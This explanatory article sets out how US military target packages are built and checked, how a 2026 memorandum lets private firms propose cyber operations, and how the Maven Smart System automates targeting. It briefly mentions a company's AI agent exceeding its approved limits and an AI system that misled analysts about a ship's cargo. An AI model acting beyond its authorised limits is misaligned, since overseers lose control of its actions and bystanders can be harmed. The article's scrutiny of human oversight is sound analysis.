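# Automated target packages: how they are built, and what goes wrong when machines take over human intelligence assessment

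## What is a target package, and who used to check it?

A target package is the file that identifies something an armed force may attack, gives the evidence for attacking it and proposes how to do so. The target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation, or something that exists only on a network, such as a website or a financial account. Air forces already kept such folders in the Second World War. For most of the time since then, specialists wrote them by hand, and other specialists read them before any attack.

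Software now does part of both jobs. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence feeds and proposes targets. Under a separate, civilian US programme that began in August 2026, companies propose cyber operations against criminal groups in similar packages. How much automation changes the process depends on what people did in the older one and which mistakes each of them could notice.

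Two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the American military process in detail. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general doctrine on choosing targets, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets the rules for the file itself. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, as Bloomberg News reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, but the 2018 edition is still the latest that the public can read.

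### What is in the file

The American military calls the package an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages built up around one entry in an intelligence database. Suppose, for example, that analysts believe a long shed on the edge of a provincial town is a workshop where an enemy army repairs its missile launchers.

The folder first gives the shed's name, any other names for it, its coordinates, and a unique code to which every later remark is attached. An analyst then picks a standard category code for the shed's main purpose and describes in free text what happens there. A physical description helps a reader tell the shed from the ones beside it. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the analyst also lists sources and chooses a confidence rating for each remark. If the analyst doesn't choose a rating, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

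In another field, staff predict how the missile force would suffer if the workshop stopped working, how long repairs would take and how the enemy would react. A further field covers civilians and protected buildings nearby. The last parts added are the proposed weapon and the exact point it should hit. For some purposes, staff use much shorter forms. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) includes an example, a two-page folder that soldiers call a baseball card.

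Some of these fields are easy to fill badly. Under the standards, a folder with an empty civilian field is incomplete, but "none identified at this time" is an acceptable entry. Each remark also carries a "date of last information", which the standards define as the date someone wrote or revised the remark, so it could be years later than the last time anyone looked at the site.

### The databases behind it

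Much of the folder's content comes from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the Pentagon's central store of finished intelligence on foreign forces and installations. It dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, began work in 2018 on a more automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), judged the old system "unable to meet current needs" and warned that MARS could also disappoint its users unless the DIA planned better for consulting them.

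Six years later the replacement is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, but under the April 2026 doctrine the authoritative targeting data is still in MIDB, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials said that in the mid-2010s some of the data on Syria, until then a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to correct it by hand. They said a similar effort on North Korea began in 2017, using new satellite images of several thousand outdated targets, and that the critical targets alone took more than a year.

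MIDB also holds the no-strike list of places that forces may not attack, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Protection depends on how a place is used, so a school can lose its protection if soldiers use it as a barracks. The list can protect a place only if someone has entered it correctly, and the standards accept that some protected places, such as residential areas, will not have their own records. Because both lists are in the same database, an error about a building is probably in the no-strike list too, and comparing the lists will not reveal it.

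### One building, step by step

The shed enters the process as a database record. An analyst at the organisation responsible for the subject, often the DIA, writes or approves the record. After that, only accounts with the right permission can change it. The analyst can catch a duplicate entry, a wrong category code or a site that has closed. Anyone else who spots a discrepancy has to file a change request and wait for the record's owner to act.

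Targeteers at a regional command, such as Central Command for the Middle East, then carry out target development, which means turning intelligence about the shed into a full folder. They start from the enemy's missile force as a whole and work down to the parts it most depends on. They also have to treat each facility as a separate target from the base around it, so a careful targeteer can notice that a building was labelled military because of the buildings around it. Before the folder goes further, a second person reviews its quality and sends it back if it falls short.

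Vetting is the check by outside agencies on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The command sends a batch of folders to the CIA; the DIA; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps. Each agency compares the folder with the intelligence it holds in its own field. For example, the NGA might point out that no launcher has stood outside the shed for three years, or the NSA might know that the repair crews have moved. Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the reviewers consider nine elements, including identity, location, function, description and sourcing. They can agree, agree with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because they have nothing on the target. If an agency doesn't respond, the command may not record an abstention and must tell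 the officer who validates the target that the agency did not vote.

The next check is validation. A senior officer, typically the command's director of operations, decides whether a strike on the shed would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, with advice from a military lawyer. The strike can be rejected on either ground, and the shed formally becomes a target only if it passes. These reviewers are badly placed to catch a false description, because they apply the law to the facts in the folder. Their one defence against outdated facts is a limit, set by each command, on the age of the intelligence behind its targets. When a target passes that limit, the validating officer must be told, and the target should come off the list until it has been vetted and validated again.

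After validation, most of the work proceeds on the assumption that the shed was identified correctly. A weaponeer works out which munition would stop the repairs and how many are needed. A certified analyst measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. The Army targeting officer Cody Sorrell explains in *Modernizing Army Target Development* that accredited work centres do this measuring, and that they must finish before anyone can estimate the harm to civilians. The analyst is probably the person most likely to catch coordinates that fall on a road or on the roof next door, but measuring a point on a roof precisely doesn't show what is under it.

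Trained staff then estimate the damage to people and property around the shed. If there is a clinic across the street, the estimate may lead the commander to choose a smaller bomb, a different hour or no strike at all. If the expected harm exceeds the command's threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. But the staff assume that the shed is a workshop, so their estimate will not normally reveal whether the shed itself is full of civilians. The lawyer uses the same figures to advise on proportionality, which means whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain.

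The commander approves, changes or rejects a ranked list on which the shed is one entry among many. Staff condense the long folders into short briefs, so the commander's chance of noticing a weak case depends on what they keep. A missing vote or a thin set of sources should be visible. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how the plans staff and then the operations staff turn the results into orders for the units that fly.

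Those units make a last check. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine calls for reassessing, during the operation, whether a planned target still matters and whether its location is accurate. A drone crew watching the shed may see a bus pull up outside, but a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates has no crew, so nobody will see the bus unless someone else is watching the site.

Damage assessment happens after the strike, too late to save the shed, but it can keep the same mistake out of the next package. The first two of its three stages cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the available intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. According to Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the DIA typically carries out this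 third stage, and commanders almost always order it soon after a noteworthy strike.

### The check that commanders may skip

Most of the people in this chain could stop a strike for one reason or another, but few of them had the job of asking whether the shed was a workshop at all. The database analyst and the targeteers did, and so did the vetting agencies, which alone came to the folder from outside the command with evidence of their own. Yet vetting is formally optional. (For soldiers, units and equipment that are military by nature, the 2016 standards do not require it in the first place.)

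The two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff differ in tone on vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and that skipping it was "not recommended", though commanders could do so. In the 2018 doctrine, they called it an "optional process" for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, and advised against vetting everything. Even after vetting, an agency's objection does not bind the commander. The April 2026 revision leaves vetting optional, according to the Los Angeles Times. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a campaign.

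The option exists because the agencies can vet only so many targets. The standards set a routine pace of about 20 targets per session, with ten working days for a reply, or 48 hours if the command can justify the hurry. At that pace, a list of 1,000 targets would take fifty sessions. If the agencies had to vet every tank depot, they would have less time for ambiguous cases, which seems a fair reason for the option. But somebody must pick out the ambiguous cases before the agencies have looked at them. A commander will send the shed for vetting if something about it seems odd. Skipping the check is most dangerous when a record is wrong but looks ordinary, because nothing about it would prompt the commander to send it for vetting.

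### Planned targets and targets that turn up

The shed is a planned target. Staff knew about it in advance and could spend weeks or years on its folder. The military calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff did not expect or had not scheduled, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel. It usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. The crew or headquarters must find the target, fix its position, track it, decide what to do, strike and assess the result. Under the 2018 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of rigour apply, but the target's file may be much less detailed before the strike. The target is still validated and checked against the no-strike list, but in compressed form. If one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may carry out every step from detection to attack with what the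 doctrine calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

Automation affects the two kinds of targeting differently. For planned targets, software mainly lets a staff produce more folders and recheck them more often. People still have time to review the folders, provided there are enough reviewers for the number produced. For a moving launcher, software mainly helps by recognising the vehicle in live images and passing the result on quickly, so a crew may have only minutes to question a misreading. Old records are less of a problem there because the images are current. They are mostly a danger with planned targets, whose folders can go years without an update and still look complete.

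### Four ways to be wrong

It helps to sort the mistakes by how the file is wrong, because different people and different software can catch each kind. In a wrong-object error, the object at the aimpoint was never what the file describes. For example, the file lists a missile workshop, but the building has always been a bus garage. An out-of-date record was once correct. The army did repair launchers in the shed, but it left and a furniture maker moved in. The February 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was largely an error of this kind. In a wrong-place error, the workshop exists and is still in use, but the coordinates are for another building. In a wrong-owner error, the file has the right object in the right place but attributes it to the wrong people, as when analysts mistake an ordinary trucking firm for an army front.

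One strike can combine several of these, and none requires a computer. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, roughly 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, explained the failure to the House intelligence committee that July.

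The CIA had proposed the target itself. Its officers had the correct street address but no coordinates, so one of them estimated the position on maps by comparing house numbers on nearby parallel streets. Soldiers use that sort of method to find their way across country, but it was far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The estimated position was that of the embassy. China had moved the embassy across the city in 1996, but none of the maps showed it at its new site, and the military and intelligence databases still listed the old address. So when staff checked the coordinates against the list of protected places, they found no conflict.

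The package then went through further reviews at the US military's European headquarters and at the Joint Staff in Washington. The reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the entry in the database, and the two matched because both came from the CIA's original estimate. Tenet called the process circular. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but nobody senior enough to stop the strike heard about his doubts. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation as unconvincing.

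In the categories above, the Belgrade bombing was a wrong-place error that reviewers missed because a record was out of date. The file was right about the object and its owner, since the directorate existed and bought arms for the Yugoslav state. Several offices had checked the package, but they had all used the same few maps and databases. American diplomats had visited the new embassy and knew where it was, but nobody reviewing the target asked them.

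## How do threats named by the government become packages built by companies?

The offices that reviewed the Belgrade package relied on evidence from the agency that had proposed the target. The civilian US programme of August 2026, run by the Justice and Homeland Security departments, uses software as a weapon against foreign criminal groups that defraud or extort Americans over the internet. Each operation still starts with a file that somebody has to check, but private companies are to propose the targets.

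The founding document is the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August. It covers two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company breaks into someone else's system to collect information while trying to stay unnoticed. In a cyber effects operation, the company manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data. Either would normally be a crime under US law without government authority. The companies must be American, pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments.

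### From a named threat to a signed approval

Suppose a gang based abroad locks the computers of a county government and demands a ransom. The county's IT office names the gang to a participating company with which the county has a commercial agreement. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies may all do this, and are meant to describe the threat well enough for the company to propose a response. The memorandum sets no standard of evidence for this first step. The county might hand over a full forensic report, or just a name and a few internet addresses.

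The company can then add information from other private firms, such as a bank or an email provider that has encountered the same gang, but only information those firms collect in their normal business. These agreements are also commercial, so the company might buy the data, although the text doesn't specify who pays whom.

A company may also be able to propose an operation based on private data alone. The memorandum lists agreements with agencies alongside agreements with firms, and it doesn't require an agency to name the threat first. KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) described the targets as "government-selected", while noting that the memorandum doesn't explain the selection. "Government-approved" would be a safer description, because in some cases officials might first hear of a target when the company's proposal arrives.

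Say the company traces the gang to a rented server in a European data centre and proposes to wipe it. The package goes to the National Coordination Center, a body that grew out of a January 2025 executive order on immigration enforcement. The State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement must then be consulted, in a step called deconfliction, to check whether the operation would interfere with their own work. For example, the FBI might already be reading the gang's messages on that server.

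The operating procedures must also include an "adjudicatory framework" to ensure that operations hit only eligible criminal groups. This is the programme's closest equivalent to military vetting. But the framework must follow a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the adjudicators will gather their own evidence or only review the company's.

Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every package, whether for surveillance or for effects. The company may not act until it has their written approval and direction. The text is less clear about whether both must agree. One passage lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel "after coordination with each other", which could mean a joint decision or just a consultation.

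If a package involves a US person, or otherwise raises questions under the Constitution or international law, the Justice Department must review it and obtain any authorisation the law requires, from a judge if necessary. For a purely foreign target, the memorandum has no general requirement for a court order. Acting without one would depart from past practice. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that law enforcement has usually had a court's authorisation, the help of foreign partners or both when taking down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They consider it an open question whether operations under the memorandum would need a judge's approval.

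The directors may not approve an operation that leads to what the memorandum calls "Critical Outcomes". These are operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the text does not say whether a higher official could approve such an operation.

This limit is narrow, because the death or injury has to be likely, not merely possible, and economic loss doesn't count. If the gang's server also held the accounts of an innocent furniture shop, wiping them would probably not be a Critical Outcome. A careful director could still refuse the package because of the harm to the shop. A company must also stop and report if it finds that an operation has gone outside its approved limits.

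### The template clause and the automation clause

The directors must write "standardized rubrics and templates for target identification" and for creating and processing the packages. A template is a fixed form, and a rubric is a guide to scoring what people put in it. The clause doesn't specify any fields or define a package, which Cooper and Chertoff take to mean a proposal that names the targets and sets out how the operation would work. The directors therefore decide whether a company's package has equivalents of any of the military folder's fields for sources, confidence and nearby civilians. A high score on the rubric wouldn't authorise anything, because written approval is a separate requirement.

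The programme is supposed to be open to both large contractors and small specialist firms, and a common form makes it easier for the directors to compare their proposals and notice what is missing. But the companies will presumably see the rubric and learn what a passing package looks like. If the form has a box for other users of the server, they will fill it in, and what they write may mean as little as the military's "none identified at this time".

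The other clause directs the Center to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. The clause doesn't mention AI, and the memorandum doesn't define "Program elements". The Center could plausibly use software to send back incomplete forms, compare the proposed internet addresses with a list of other agencies' operations, rank the packages or draft summaries for the directors. It could not let software approve a package, because the memorandum requires the directors' written approval.

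The clause leaves open how much a director must read. A director who signs after reading half a page of machine-written summary has arguably reviewed the package. The memorandum sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the director to look at the underlying evidence. Unless the directors' own procedures fill that gap, every package will still have a human signature, but there could be much less human judgement behind it.

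The memorandum also has no specific rule on the companies' own use of AI, whether to build packages or to carry out operations. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring read the document as encouraging automation and warn that autonomous tools will quickly outpace human oversight. The encouragement applies only to the Center, but the lawyers' concern is still relevant to companies because nothing in the memorandum stops them from using such tools.

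The naming of threats could also become automatic. The FBI's separate cyber strategy, published in September 2026 and summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified*, includes AI agents that work under human review and automated sharing of threat indicators with trusted companies. If agencies used similar feeds to name threats under the August programme, a company could receive a lead that no official had looked at individually. There is no sign so far that agencies plan to do this.

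### The missing procedures

The answers to most of these questions depend on the operating procedures, which the directors had to establish by 11 October 2026. The directors can approve only operations that comply with those procedures, so the programme can't properly start until the procedures exist.

The latest detailed news is from four days after the deadline, when *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and moving to fill leadership positions, and that payment and legal protection for the companies remained unresolved. As of early December, no public report could be found that the directors had issued the procedures. They may have done so privately, since the memorandum doesn't require them to publish anything and parts of the procedures must follow the classified annex.

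Meanwhile, the offices around the programme are changing. The directors owe their first status report by 8 February 2027 to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), Sean Cairncross lost his post as national cyber director in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is the nominee. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported that the White House also plans to move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The directors must coordinate the procedures with the Homeland Security Council.

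### What the companies and agencies stand to gain

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives" to disrupt hostile networks. But the August memorandum includes nothing about whether or how the government will pay companies. Cooper and Chertoff expect future solicitations to cover payment, because US law generally bars agencies from accepting free services.

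How the government pays the company will matter a great deal. A company on a flat retainer gains little from proposing one more operation. A company paid per operation earns money each time the directors approve one, but not for the hours its analysts spend establishing that a suspicious server belongs to somebody harmless. A military targeteer earns the same salary whether or not the target folder passes vetting.

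Even without a fee per operation, companies would have reasons to look productive. Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, told KMUW that many people would see the programme as an "onramp" to other government work. In IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), the security adviser Aaron Turner said that talented people could now form a start-up and profit from work that used to go to the big Washington contractors. Interest in this work predates the memorandum. In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described the plan to enlist private firms. Defense One (2026) reported that by April contractors were already bidding for offensive cyber work, although the limits on it were unclear.

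The agencies have interests too. The memorandum permits them to make commercial agreements with the companies, and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), encourages such agreements. The memorandum does not exclude the Justice and Homeland Security departments from making them, so a single department could name the gang, hold the company's contract and supply the director who signs the approval. A county that has just lost its computer systems mostly wants something done, and it is badly placed to judge whether the company has traced the right people.

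The most serious weakness is probably that the directors will read a file the company assembled from data it chose. If an analyst leaves out a server log that points to a different group, the directors may never learn that it existed. Deconfliction could help if one of the agencies happens to know the server, but those agencies are there to protect their own operations, not to test the evidence as military vetting does.

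One remedy would be for the government to choose the targets, as two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, propose in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*. Officials would list the permitted targets and share the intelligence behind the list with the companies. Officials would then have their own evidence before any proposal reached them.

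The memorandum does have safeguards of its own, and they differ in how much they bear on these incentives:

- **Vetting.** The directors must set minimum standards for technical skill, past performance, secure premises, staff checks and reliability. This should keep out incompetent firms, but it doesn't change what a competent one gains from an approval.
- **Disclosure.** A company must tell the Center about all its commercial agreements with agencies and data suppliers. This seems the most useful of the four, since a reviewer who knows that a package rests on a client's data can treat it with more suspicion. There is no duty to tell the public.
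- **Review at least once a year.** The directors must have procedures for deciding whether each company stays in the programme. The memorandum gives no criteria for the decision. A review that counted wrong packages would encourage care, and one that counted completed operations would do the opposite.
- **A bond of at least $1 million.** The company would forfeit this money if it broke its contract.

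Under the memorandum, the procedures must allow the two departments to require a bond, but the departments don't have to require one. Several accounts get this slightly wrong, including KMUW's and the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, which both describe the bond as a condition that every company must meet. Any bond must be at least a million dollars, a sum that could ruin a start-up but would hardly trouble a large defence contractor.

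More importantly, the company forfeits the bond for breach of contract, and a wrong package isn't necessarily a breach. If the company honestly misidentifies the server, the directors approve the package, and the company does exactly what they approved, it keeps its money unless the contract makes accuracy an obligation. The memorandum also doesn't provide for paying a forfeited bond to the person whose server the company wiped.

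### Who is liable for a mistake

That person might first think of suing the company. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. It also lets people who suffer damage from a violation sue the violator, as Cooley explains. The programme appears to rely on an exemption in section 1030(f) of the act, which covers the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This is probably why the memorandum emphasises federal control so often. The argument is that if the company acts purely on the government's behalf, its break-in is the government's own activity. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers a private firm, so the question may stay open until a company is taken to court.

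Much would then depend on whether the company stayed within its approval. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from state-law damages claims when they do what the government directed. But Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court ruling, in a case involving the contractor Fluor, that this protection doesn't cover conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. A company would be exposed to such claims if it wiped a second server on its own initiative, or if its AI agent exceeded its limits, since the agent would then be operating outside government supervision. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) gave a similar warning in October in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

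A company that followed a mistaken approval exactly would have a much better defence, because it could point to the directors' signatures. The owner of the server might then have nobody to sue successfully, since the memorandum creates no new claim against the government. If courts accepted that defence, a signed approval would move much of the legal risk of a bad package away from the company that wrote it, and would remove one of the ordinary reasons for a company to double-check its evidence.

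Lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum protects companies from criminal liability. The Crowell & Moring alert, republished as Mondaq's *License To Hack?*, describes it as purporting to give immunity from federal prosecution. Cooper and Chertoff write that no legal doctrine provides such immunity and that a company would need a promise in its contract or in a side letter. The memorandum's text supports their reading, since it grants no immunity and only requires the programme to comply with the anti-hacking law. It is also unclear whether companies would be safe from state prosecutors. The Crowell lawyers also warn that if the government later put gang members on trial, the defence might be entitled to see the company's secret tools and learn the names of its staff.

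Foreign law is an even harder problem, because most of the servers will be abroad. Most countries treat unauthorised access to a computer as a crime wherever the intruder is, and Cooley notes that a US government contract gives no protection in a foreign court. If the data centre in the example were in Germany, German prosecutors could in principle charge the company's employees, regardless of what the two directors in Washington had signed.

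Companies would like the government to promise to cover their losses. Agencies generally can't make an open-ended promise, since it might commit them to spending money that Congress hasn't authorised. There is an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks, which WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes as common in nuclear work and weapons deployment. Nobody has settled whether hacking qualifies. The legal basis could also disappear after a company has acted on it. "When legal authorities evaporate, you can bet liability will be an issue," the security specialist Jake Williams told IANS. The CSIS analysts want Congress to give participating companies blanket protection for the first year and then reconsider. This would reassure the companies but leave a bystander whose server was wiped even worse off.

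The memorandum gives firms that only supply data no new protection for sharing it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might help, but when Cooper and Chertoff wrote in September, it was in force only through short extensions, and the next was expected to end on 11 December. Cooley advises such firms to find out, before they sign anything, how their data and their name could end up in a federally authorised operation.

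### The case for the programme and the case against

Supporters point to the scale of cyber-enabled crime, to which American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet. The agencies are stretched, while large technology companies own much of the infrastructure that criminals use, and the CSIS analysts judge that some of these companies have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's. Microsoft and Google already have units that disrupt criminal networks, within tight legal limits. The analysts think private operations could add speed and scale against ransomware groups, high-volume fraudsters and the scam compounds of East Asia. They also see a chance to bring in small specialist firms that the government's rigid purchasing system has shut out, while China has built an active market of private suppliers.

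Supporters can also argue that the programme is less radical than the headlines suggest. Companies have long done offensive cyber work for the government under contract. "Hacking back" usually means a victim retaliates on its own authority, which this programme does not allow. WilmerHale (2026) calls it a specialised framework for "contractor-supported cyber operations", which fits the text better than "hack back", the term in Cooley's title.

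Critics worry most about what happens after a successful operation. Some criminal gangs work with hostile governments. Lawyers at Steptoe warn that attacking these gangs could lead those governments to escalate their own cyber campaigns, including against participating companies. Companies have told policymakers they fear retaliation against their staff, particularly from drug cartels, which the CSIS analysts believe the administration would include among the targets.

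Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* adds that attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack, is still too unreliable to support this kind of action. It also quotes Neil Shah, an industry analyst, on the data that firms now share to help others block attacks. He thinks the effect would be "detrimental" if companies used that data to disrupt or destroy systems, and that security chiefs will want assurances about where their information goes. Firms that don't get those assurances might well share less, which would weaken everyone's defences.

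The need to rule out state actors weakens the argument about speed. The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and the CSIS analysts, who support the programme, expect that telling criminals from state actors could take months of intelligence work. By then the gang may have moved to another server. The directors could save time by accepting weaker evidence, but that would increase the risk of hitting the wrong people. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon staffer, told KMUW that the companies would probably be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminal enterprises.

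The argument about capacity is stronger, though it applies mainly to writing the packages. Fifty companies could produce far more proposals than the government's own staff, but the same two directors would have to review them all. The memorandum offers those directors automation but doesn't specify any extra reviewers. The CSIS analysts recommend starting with a pilot, such as one that seizes criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would ease the problem by keeping the number of packages low while the directors learned how often the companies were wrong, and money taken from the wrong wallet can at least be returned.

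## How does software fill in a target package?

The civilian programme has no public template or software yet. The US military has been automating target packages for years, and enough is public about its main tool, the Maven Smart System, to follow a package from the first sensor data to the damage report. The fullest account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Much of this material shows what the software can do in a presentation, and a tired staff in the middle of a war may well use it differently.

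### Where Maven came from

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir has been the main contractor since. The project's products include computer-vision models. The Maven Smart System is the software where people see the models' results next to other intelligence and act on them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the project's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and bring AI straight to the people who run operations. An operations officer can therefore start a package from something on the screen, without waiting for an analyst to propose it.

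The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. The test went rather badly, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, but by 2022 the corps relied on Maven for its targeting. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year contract then opened it to thousands of users at five regional and other major commands. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Since October, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

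Most of these people probably never touch a target package. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, and that staff now also use it for supplies and budgets.

### From the sensors to a labelled box

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and has drawn on more since. They include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Analysts used to consult many of these on separate systems, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Cukor, who ran the project, has said that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are his impression, but few people seem to dispute that collecting data took up most of the time.

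At this step, the software converts the different formats and puts each record on one map with its time and place. People decide which feeds to connect and who may see them. The software has not yet filled in any field of the package, but it will copy these times and places into later fields.

Next, a computer vision model trained on labelled pictures searches each new image for similar shapes. For every match, such models typically return a rectangle, a label such as "missile launcher" and a score for the quality of the match. The user sees a yellow box around the object. Somebody has to set the minimum score for the box to appear. A lower threshold catches more real launchers but also mislabels more harmless vehicles, such as milk tankers. A person is supposed to confirm or correct each label, and the software makes this quick to do. The label, the position and the time of the image can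 then go into the package without anyone typing them.

This works much better for a launcher that drives out of a tunnel than for the shed on the edge of town. A launcher has a recognisable shape, but a missile workshop and a furniture workshop can have the same roof. Computer vision can count the lorries in the yard or detect a new fence, but evidence of the shed's purpose has to come from another source, such as an intercepted call, an informant or, very often, the existing database record. The user may then see a years-old description beside a picture taken this morning, and could easily assume that someone has checked one against the other.

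### Joining the records

The software also has to work out which records concern the same place or thing. It usually compares coordinates, times, names and identity codes, and links the records that match closely enough. Suppose an informant once mentioned "the repair yard north of town", a satellite image shows a shed there, and a soldier's phone was active 200 metres away. If the software links all three to the shed, it fills in the source field automatically and the case looks well supported, but the soldier may have been in the café across the road. An analyst can remove a false link only if something makes them suspect it.

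Linked records may also share an origin, as the target sheet and the database did in the Belgrade case. With 179 feeds, one old report is much more likely to appear several times and look like agreement between sources. The remedy is to record where each item originally came from, which is harder than recording which feed delivered it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a possible failure at this step. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and open-source data.

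### From a box to a card on a board

A user who thinks a detection matters selects it and makes it a candidate target. According to Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product sheet for the company's target-management software, each target is then a card on a board, like those office teams use to track tasks. Users move the card from column to column, for example from "In Investigation" to "Sent for Approval", and later to execution and damage assessment. Maven's current screens may differ.

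The card has six configurable parts: the stage the target has reached, the approvals it needs, a log of changes, a profile, a location and the attached intelligence. The software keeps the log and can tie the location to an object's live position, so that the coordinates update as a launcher moves. People write the profile, attach documents and pictures, and decide when to move the card. The software also brings up "key supporting intelligence" to attach. Palantir's sheet doesn't mention a search for intelligence that counts against the target, which would be more useful in the case of the shed.

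The software can warn users that intelligence is getting old and show them no-strike list entries near the target. Both features could prevent mistakes, but they depend on accurate records.

Each organisation sets up its own columns. A command could give vetting a column that no card may skip, or it could leave vetting off the board, since American doctrine makes it optional. Permissions also limit which columns a user can see. In Palantir's own example, an imagery analyst can see only the two columns named above. This is sensible security, but an analyst who had second thoughts about the shed would not see that its card had moved on to execution.

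### Choosing a weapon and sending the order

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a target and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by distance, time to strike and fuel required. The user's choice fills the weapon field. The ranking covers less than a weaponeer's assessment. The closest aircraft may be carrying a bomb that would not stop the repairs, or one that would also wreck the clinic across the street.

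Once a person approves an Army strike, Maven sends the target data and the fire order directly to the system that controls the artillery. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of location errors. But it also means that no clerk has a chance to notice when the coordinates are in the middle of a town.

Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that, according to a Palantir representative, a message went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to release the missile. In trials, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said that a human stays involved and that each military decides, within the law, how much to automate.

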